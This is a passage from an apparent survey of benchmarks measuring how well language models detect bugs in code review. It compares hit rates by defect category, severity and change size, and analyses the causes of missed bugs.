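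The table gives the seven models' average hit rates for defects that affect how a program behaves. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| Category | What it covers | Share of all defects | Average hit rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks | Unhandled states and error conditions | 4.8% | 56% | 48–65% |
| Resources | Handling of variables, resources and state | 3.6% | 50% | 39–64% |
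| Logic | Algorithms, business rules and control flow | 13.4% | 50% | 42–65% |
| Interfaces | How components call each other | 5.2% | 45% | 36–58% |
| Security | Security and privacy risks | 0.6% | 42% | 28–57% |
| External support | Use of outside systems and libraries | 3.2% | 41% | 29–52% |
| Performance | Speed and efficiency | 3.7% | 40% | 30–54% |

Average detection rates for the easiest and hardest categories differ by about 15 points. The gap between models is nearly twice as large, with overall rates ranging from 34% for Qwen3 Max to 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku found a larger share of defects in its weakest functional category (52%) than Kimi K2 found in its strongest (48%). Qwen's overall rate is low partly because it found only 14% of the defects in C# code, compared with 37% to 41% in the other languages. Kimi's overall rate was only 35%, even though it had no similar drop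 in any one language.

Zheng and colleagues say that the same categories are easy or hard for most models. Their results support this for the easier functional categories. All seven models had their highest hit rate on missing checks, and logic and resources came next, in either order, for every model except GLM-4.7. The hardest category varied more across models. It was security for three, performance for two and external support for two.

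The low rate for security is especially uncertain. The benchmark has about 5,400 defects, an average of 2.37 per pull request, and only 0.63% of them, or about 34, are security defects. If a model finds 42% of 34 defects, the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 27% to 59%, which includes the averages for all the other categories. The performance category has about 200 defects, so its gap with missing checks is unlikely to be due to chance.

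Missing checks were also among the easiest bugs in Ilić Vulićević's test of small models, perhaps because they follow a familiar pattern.

The rates also depend on information that a first reviewer would not have. In each round, the prompt includes the earlier review discussion and the latest code. Suppose a reviewer wrote in the first round that a function crashes on an empty list, and the author has not fixed it. In the second round, a model can find this defect by reading the reviewer's comment. The benchmark counts new defects, unresolved ones like this, and even ones that the author has just fixed. The published hit rates combine all three, so they probably overestimate how many defects a model would find from the code alone.

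The discussion may also affect how the categories rank, if reviewers describe a missing check more explicitly than, say, a performance problem. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the discussion contains clearer clues for the easier categories.

PR-Agent, an existing review tool designed for a single round, did much worse with some of the same models. Gemini 3 Flash found 54% of the defects with a direct prompt and 15% through PR-Agent. The researchers suggest that the tool may lose relevant information when it selects or processes the context. If so, part of the direct prompt's advantage comes from the discussion. But PR-Agent made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Max, so the discussion cannot be the whole explanation.

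### Bugs traced back from later fixes

Pereira and colleagues start from bugs that someone later fixed, which avoids the problem of earlier comments. Their benchmark has 174 defects from SWE-bench Verified, each traced to one pull request. They first used a language model to remove bugs it classified as impossible for a reviewer to prevent, so the detection rates apply only to bugs that seemed catchable.

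They ran each of four models in two ways. In the first, the model read the change and its description once and wrote comments. In the second, it then reread the change and its own comments to look for bugs it had missed. These are the detection rates, averaged over three judges:

| Model | One pass | With rereading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
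| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial review tool, found 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges considered most of its comments useful. A tool can therefore give sensible advice and still miss the most important bug.

Current agents can find more than about a third of bugs. Yang and colleagues' best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that were discovered after a merge. It used a newer model than the four in CR-Bench-v2, and it could search the project and run code, while those four had no tools. The two sets of bugs also differ, so the gap does not measure the value of tools or of newer models.

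The category results are much weaker evidence than the overall rates. Of the 174 defects, 144 (82.8%) are "structural", which covers wrong conditions, arithmetic errors, overflows, uninitialised variables and missing paths through the code. Off-by-one errors would probably count as structural too. The label combines several bug types that other tests separate, so its single rate gives little information about any one of them.

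The only other category with at least ten cases has 19 defects, all in how components or systems work together. With rereading, GPT-5.2 found 30% of these defects and 36% of the structural ones. GPT-5-mini found 37% of these and 34% of the structural ones. Neither difference is meaningful with so few cases. The remaining categories have seven, three and one case, and there are no concurrency or security bugs.

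Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported in the first version of *CR-Bench* that none of their four agents found any memory defects. They considered this plausible because such problems usually show up when a program runs. The evidence is thin, since the second version has only one memory defect, and one of its three judges marked that defect as found by GPT-5-mini.

A result of zero out of one is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0% to 79% (95% Wilson interval). All the projects are also in Python, which manages memory automatically, so the case is weak evidence about C. In Bayer and colleagues' test, models found more than half of the memory-safety violations in C on average just by reading the code.

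The category labels also changed between versions. Both versions have 174 defects, but 79.9% were labeled structural in the first and 82.8% in the second, a difference of five defects. This barely affects the rate for the structural group, but moving one or two defects can greatly change the rate for a category with only three.

### Whether models find the serious defects

A low overall detection rate would matter less if models mostly missed trivial problems. In MCR-Bench, detection rises somewhat with severity, though with one exception:

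| Severity | Share of defects | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 41% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45% |
| Major | 20.2% | 52% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52% |

A "blocker" is a defect that stops development or testing until someone fixes it. Every model had a lower hit rate on blockers than on major defects, although Zheng and colleagues describe detection as generally better for severe defects. There are only about 125 blockers and 50 critical defects, so the rates for both are less certain than the others.

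Severity also overlaps with category. The trivial defects are cosmetic problems such as misspellings, while the critical ones cause crashes, data loss or severe memory leaks. Models may find more of the severe defects because they are better at spotting certain kinds of bug, or because reviewers discuss dangerous bugs more explicitly.

In CR-Bench-v2, which has no earlier rounds of discussion, GPT-5.2 with rereading found 46% of the 56 high-severity defects and 27% of the 105 medium ones. GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap, but the two weaker models showed little difference. Yang and colleagues also found that less severe bugs were harder to detect, after controlling for other features of the bug and the change. The evidence therefore suggests that severe bugs are somewhat easier to detect, at least for stronger models.

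### Later rounds of review

As a review continues, the discussion gets longer and a model has to keep track of which defects the author has already fixed. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 score for each round, which incorrect comments also lower. Averaged over the seven models, the score falls from 0.52 in the second round to 0.46 in the sixth and 0.37 in the tenth.

The last figure is unreliable because few pull requests reached the tenth round. About 85% had three to five rounds, and four of the seven models have exactly the same score in the tenth. Not every model declined steadily. GPT-5.2 scored 0.60 in both the second and ninth rounds.

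Part of the decline may come from harder problems in the code, since a change that needs eight rounds of review probably contains harder problems than one that needs two. Researchers could isolate the effect of the longer discussion by giving a model the same code with and without the earlier discussion.

Models have trouble tracking the status of defects. When they correctly identified a defect, they also had to say whether it was new, still open, fixed or back again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right status about 80% of the time, but Qwen3 Max only 44%. The most common error was calling a fixed defect new, which would send the developer a complaint about a problem that no longer exists.

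### The size of the change

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, give results by the number of lines in a change. They tested five models on 100 small examples with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs. These are the F1 scores for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Lines in the change | Changes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.800 |
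| 50–150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

Kumar and colleagues' data cannot separate the effect of size from whether the bug was planted or came from a real pull request, although they call size the dominant predictor of performance. No planted example is longer than 40 lines. The two larger groups therefore contain only real pull requests, and all but two of the changes in the smaller groups are planted. Between the two larger groups, the score falls only from 0.070 to 0.043.

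The scoring of the real pull requests may also explain much of the collapse. The researchers treated the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, but they do not describe reversing the fix before showing it to the models. If the models saw the fix as submitted, the bug was in the old lines, and a model that found nothing wrong with the new code might have been right. In a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests with defects chosen by people, Haiku found 41% of the defects and had an F1 score of 0.36, so real pull requests are not always as hard for it as the table implies.

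The same mixture affects the study's category results. Each of the five models found about 70% of the security defects but 13% to 25% of the logic defects. The planted bugs included many simple security flaws, such as SQL injection and hardcoded passwords, so this gap may largely reflect the difference between planted and real bugs. The gap is therefore not good evidence against MCR-Bench's lower rate for security.

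Four of the five models found none of the performance defects, and the fifth found 4.5%. Size is a less likely explanation here, because the planted bugs included performance problems such as the "N+1 query", in which a program fetches a list from a database and then sends another query for each item. The delay may go unnoticed with ten items but can be serious with 100,000. Kumar and colleagues argue that a change alone does not show how much data the program will handle.

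The number of defects in a pull request is another rough measure of how much a reviewer has to find. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a review tool using Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38.35% of the labelled problems in pull requests that had one, but 8.88% in those that had five or more. At those rates, the tool would find an average of about 0.4 problems in a pull request with either one problem or five. It may therefore have found a similar number of problems however many there were, much as Paina and colleagues' agents stopped after a few findings. Precision stayed stable, so more incorrect comments do not explain the drop in detection rate.

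Detection rates may also depend on how many files a reviewer has to connect. The pull requests in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) range from 5 to 797 added lines and from 1 to 83 files. Models found almost none of the defects that required reasoning about dependencies between files. They also did worse when the researchers added more context to the prompt.

Yang and colleagues found that agents do worse on larger changes. This is better evidence about size itself, because their analysis accounted for other features of the project, the change and the bug. Agents were also less likely to detect bugs in changes that mixed different kinds of work, and bugs that required reasoning beyond the edited lines. Large pull requests often mix work and contain such bugs. Splitting them would reduce the size and the mixture of work in each, but a reviewer would still have to connect code in different places to find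 some of the bugs.

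## What analyses of missed bugs say about the causes

To find out why models miss bugs, some researchers have examined each miss and assigned it to a cause, a method known as coding. Bayer and colleagues did this for C programs, using the explanation each model wrote before its verdict. Zheng and colleagues did it for pull requests, using the code changes, the review discussion and the history of each defect.

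### 1,069 misses in C programs

In one run of Bayer and colleagues' test, the 14 models passed a buggy program 1,069 times. The researchers read some of these answers themselves and had Claude Opus 4.7 assign all of them to causes:

- **Overlooked case (44%):** the model never considers the input or path that triggers the bug.
- **Noticed but dismissed (27%):** the model describes the bug and then explains it away.
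- **Wrong reasoning (19%):** the model makes a mistake in logic or arithmetic, or in following the order of execution.
- **"Can" confused with "must" (8%):** the model finds that the program can behave correctly and concludes that it always will.

The remaining 1% were superficial answers. The causes differ greatly between properties:

| Property | Misses | Overlooked case | Noticed but dismissed | Wrong reasoning | "Can" confused with "must" |
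|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 273 | 68% | 28% | 3% | under 1% |
| Overflow | 214 | 40% | 32% | 27% | 2% |
| Termination | 136 | 7% | 18% | 26% | 49% |
| Reachability | 241 | 37% | 21% | 33% | 5% |
| Data races | 205 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 0% |

Overlooked cases dominate in memory safety, where a program may be safe on most inputs. One program in the set looks for the first zero in an array of 1,024 arbitrary numbers:

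```c
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++) { if (i >= 1024) break; }
```

The valid positions are 0 to 1023. If the array contains no zero, `i` reaches 1024, and the loop reads `A[1024]` before the check that would have stopped it. Qwen3-8B missed this off-by-one error in all eight runs. In one published answer, it wrote that the accesses were valid because the array was on the stack, the memory area for local variables. After training on bug traces, and with extended reasoning on, the model found the error in all four runs.

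These percentages are shares of the misses, so they do not show how often each kind of failure happens. Races have the highest share of dismissed bugs, but memory safety has slightly more dismissals in total (77 against 72). For each property, 14 models were tested on 50 buggy programs, which gives about 700 answers. Models noticed and dismissed the bug in 10% to 11% of answers for memory safety, overflow and races. The rate of overlooked bugs varies much more, at 27% of answers for memory safety, 15% for races and 1% for termination.

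Judging from the published detection rates, the six weakest models also account for about three-quarters of the misses, and Opus 4.7 for only about 20 misses. The percentages therefore mainly describe models that find between 39% and 57% of the bugs. The strongest models may miss bugs for a different mix of reasons.

### A loop that never reaches zero

The loop used earlier to introduce termination bugs shows how hard it can be to assign a single cause:

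```c
while (x != 0) { x = x - 2; }
```

The loop never ends if `x` starts at an odd number. From 5, it falls to 3 and then to 1. The next result would be −1, which an unsigned integer cannot hold, so C adds 2³² and `x` becomes 4,294,967,295. Subtracting 2 keeps an odd number odd, so `x` eventually falls to 1 and wraps around again.

The loop ends from any even starting value, so a model that tried only 4 and 10 would overlook the bug. Mistral Large 3 did try an odd starting value and found that `x` would wrap around, but it gave the new value as 4,294,967,294, which is one too low. It then wrongly concluded that the loop always ends because repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number eventually gives 0.

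This answer contains two mistakes. If `x` had wrapped around to 4,294,967,294, which is even, the loop would have ended. The claim about odd numbers is also false, and would lead to the wrong verdict even with the right value. A coder could label the miss "wrong reasoning" because of these mistakes, or "noticed but dismissed" because the answer mentions the wraparound but describes it as harmless.

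Another termination example fits the "can" and "must" category more clearly. On each pass, a loop gets an arbitrary yes-or-no value and stops if the value is yes. Mistral Large 3 concluded that the loop would end because a yes could come at any time. But the value could also be no every time, and the prompt defined termination as every possible execution reaching the end. Misreading the property, rather than the code, caused many of the missed termination bugs and 23 of the 31 false alarms.

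That does not explain all the termination misses. Seven of the 14 models missed a loop that changes two numbers, i and j. If i is smaller, the loop swaps them. If i is larger, it sets j equal to i. If they are equal, it subtracts 1 from i. Starting from (4, 5), the pair becomes (5, 4), then (5, 5), then (4, 5) again, so the loop never ends. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation, i keeps falling and must reach zero, but the swap raises it again.

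### Bugs that models notice and dismiss

In the program that writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, Devstral 2 calculated both sizes correctly but called the extra byte acceptable because it would still be on the stack and would not crash the program. The scoring counts this answer as a miss, just as it would if the model had never compared the sizes.

A developer who read the explanation could still have found this bug. The 292 dismissed bugs account for about 8% of all answers on buggy programs. Counting them all as detections would raise the models' average detection rate from 69% to about 77%. It could also add false alarms, because models may describe and dismiss many supposed bugs in correct programs, and a developer would have to check those. The number of such false alarms is unknown because Bayer and colleagues coded only wrong verdicts.

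A model can also give the right verdict while dismissing the real bug. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function with a flaw in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a different call and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice".

### Misses in multi-round review

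For MCR-Bench, four programmers first examined a tenth of the errors to draw up a list of causes, and then used it to sort all of them, adding causes where needed. They sorted the misses as follows:

| Cause | What happened | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten between rounds | The model stopped mentioning a defect that was still there | 25.1% |
| Long-range dependency | The defect involved other files or effects elsewhere in the program | 23.4% |
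| Semantic defect | Finding it required understanding what the code should do | 22.3% |
| Fix wrongly assumed complete | The author had fixed only part of the problem | 15.2% |
| Undue trust in the developer | The model accepted a claim without checking the code | 6.5% |
| Other | | 7.5% |

Three of these causes depend on earlier rounds of review: forgotten defects, incomplete fixes and undue trust in the developer. Together they account for 46.8% of the misses, so nearly half of them have little bearing on how well a model reviews a change for the first time.

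The word "forgotten" is also partly an interpretation. The prompt includes the earlier discussion, so it usually still mentions any defect that a reviewer has already raised. The model may have failed to use that information, or it may have left the defect out because someone had already reported it.

Trust in the developer is similarly hard to establish as the cause of a missed bug. Suppose a reviewer points out that a function crashes if its input is an empty list or `None`. The developer adds a check for the empty list only and replies, "Fixed." If the model then reports nothing, it may have relied on the reply, or it may have misread the new check as covering both cases. Researchers could check by removing the reply and running the model again. If it then reported the `None` problem consistently, the reply was probably the cause.

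### Why the two lists cannot be combined

Bayer and colleagues' causes describe how a model's argument fails, while most of Zheng and colleagues' describe what information the model needed or failed to use, so the same miss can be categorized differently in each. In the earlier example, `greeting` crashes because `find_user`, in another file, returns `None` for an unknown name. A model that misses this bug has overlooked the unknown-name case in Bayer and colleagues' terms, and missed a long-range dependency in Zheng and colleagues'.

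Some causes can appear in only one of the lists. For example, losing information from earlier rounds can't explain a missed bug in a single C program, because there are no earlier rounds. In a review, the output may contain only the final comments, so a defect that the model detected and then ruled out can leave no trace. The bugs also differ, since most of the defects in MCR-Bench concern maintainability. Adding the percentages or ranking all the causes in one table would mix overlapping categories from different sets of bugs.

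Other researchers have used different lists of causes. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) used a language model to sort the errors of security-trained models into eight types. It attributed missed flaws mainly to applying the wrong vulnerability category and to blind spots about concurrency. The most common cause a study finds depends partly on which causes its researchers listed.

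Neither Bayer and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues break their causes down by program length, so their coding does not measure an effect of length. There are still reasons to expect one. Long-range dependencies are more likely in larger projects. Overlooked cases may also become more common as programs grow, because each independent `if` can double the number of paths, and ten of them can create 1,024.

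### Whether models overlook missing code

Many bugs are omissions, and models might be worse at noticing a missing line than a wrong one. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing.

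An ordinary file-comparison program could find the removed lines perfectly. On pull requests, the best of the 14 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, had an F1 score of only 40%. When sentences from the Harry Potter books were inserted instead, all three models tested scored at least 86%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between finding removed and inserted text, because a line from a novel is conspicuous in a code change, while the removed lines were ordinary code.

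The researchers suggest that language models miss omitted lines because attention, the mechanism that relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests, without extended reasoning, rose from 36% to 65%. This fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where each gap is, which makes the task easier for any reader.

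Length had little to do with the low scores on pull requests. Across three models, it accounted for about 8% of the variation in pull request scores, compared with 55% of the variation in poem scores.

Yet missing checks were the easiest functional defects in MCR-Bench and among the easiest bugs in Ilić Vulićević's test of small models. A likely explanation is that a missing check often leaves a suspicious line behind. This function has two omissions:

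```python
def open_image(path):
    kind = path.split(".")[1]
    if kind == "png": return read_png(path)
    if kind == "jpg": return read_jpg(path)
```

The program doesn't check for a file name without a dot, such as `photo`, so the second line crashes when it gets one. A reader can suspect this from the line itself, because `[1]` only works if the name has a second part. In that way the line is rather like the marker in AbsenceBench. But if the program should also open GIF files, nothing in the code points to the missing GIF branch, as in the earlier example of a missing image format.

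This would also explain why the agents in Paina and colleagues' test reported relatively many unhandled degenerate values, such as an empty input, but relatively few missing branches.

The high scores for missing checks may also be partly due to Ilić Vulićević's loose scoring and to the earlier review comments in MCR-Bench's prompts. Lu and colleagues scored more strictly, requiring an answer to give the same root cause as a reference based on the fix and its discussion. For null-pointer errors, which often come from a missing check, 72.5% of the answers failed, the highest failure rate among the five most common weaknesses.

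When the prompt named the weakness, that failure rate fell to 52%, a larger improvement than for any of the other four. Models may therefore find a missing check more easily when told to look for one. But the figures cover only ten null-pointer flaws and their repaired versions, so they are weak evidence on their own.

AbsenceBench also differs from bug detection because it gives models the original text and removes lines whether or not the code needs them. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. A more direct test would remove a check from some correct programs and a branch from others, then compare how often models notice each kind of omission without seeing the originals.

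### What an explanation can reveal about a miss

A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Even if it does, a mistake in the explanation did not necessarily cause the miss, because correct verdicts often come with mistakes too, as in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*. Lu and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of the correct verdicts from ten models. Bayer and colleagues would need to code a sample of correct answers the same way to find out which mistakes are more common when a model misses a bug.

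The largest category, "overlooked case", also describes the misses more than it explains them. It means that the answer does not mention the case that triggers the bug. The model may not have thought of that case, may have stopped too early, or may have misunderstood an earlier line that led to it.

Lu and colleagues found that errors often occur together, as when a model misreads the order of execution and then builds a false argument on that misreading. Giving each miss a single cause hides these combinations. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* had a similar problem when it used OpenAI's Codex to sort false alarms by cause. Most of Codex's sorting errors involved explanations with several contributing factors, because it did not choose the main one consistently.

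The coding of the misses is another source of uncertainty. In Bayer and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 coded the misses and was also one of the models tested. Only about 20 of the 1,069 misses were its own, so favouring its own answers could hardly change the totals. A systematic bias, such as choosing "overlooked case" whenever an answer was unclear, could change them much more. Bayer and colleagues read some of the answers but do not report how often they agreed with Opus. Zheng and colleagues used human coders but give no agreement figure for the causes of misses.

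Agreement can be reasonably good when researchers measure it. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort 2,846 flawed explanations into 12 types of error, and its agreement with human experts was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can do the coding themselves on a smaller scale. For *To Err is Machine* (2024), three researchers independently rated 300 explanations from 14 older models and found no error in 44% of the explanations.

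Agreement between coders shows that they read the explanations the same way, but they could all be wrong about the cause. A stronger test would be to change the suspected cause and run the model again. For example, if the model seems to have overlooked a case, researchers could add the input that triggers the bug to the prompt. If the model still judged the program correct, failing to think of that input was not the only reason it missed the bug.
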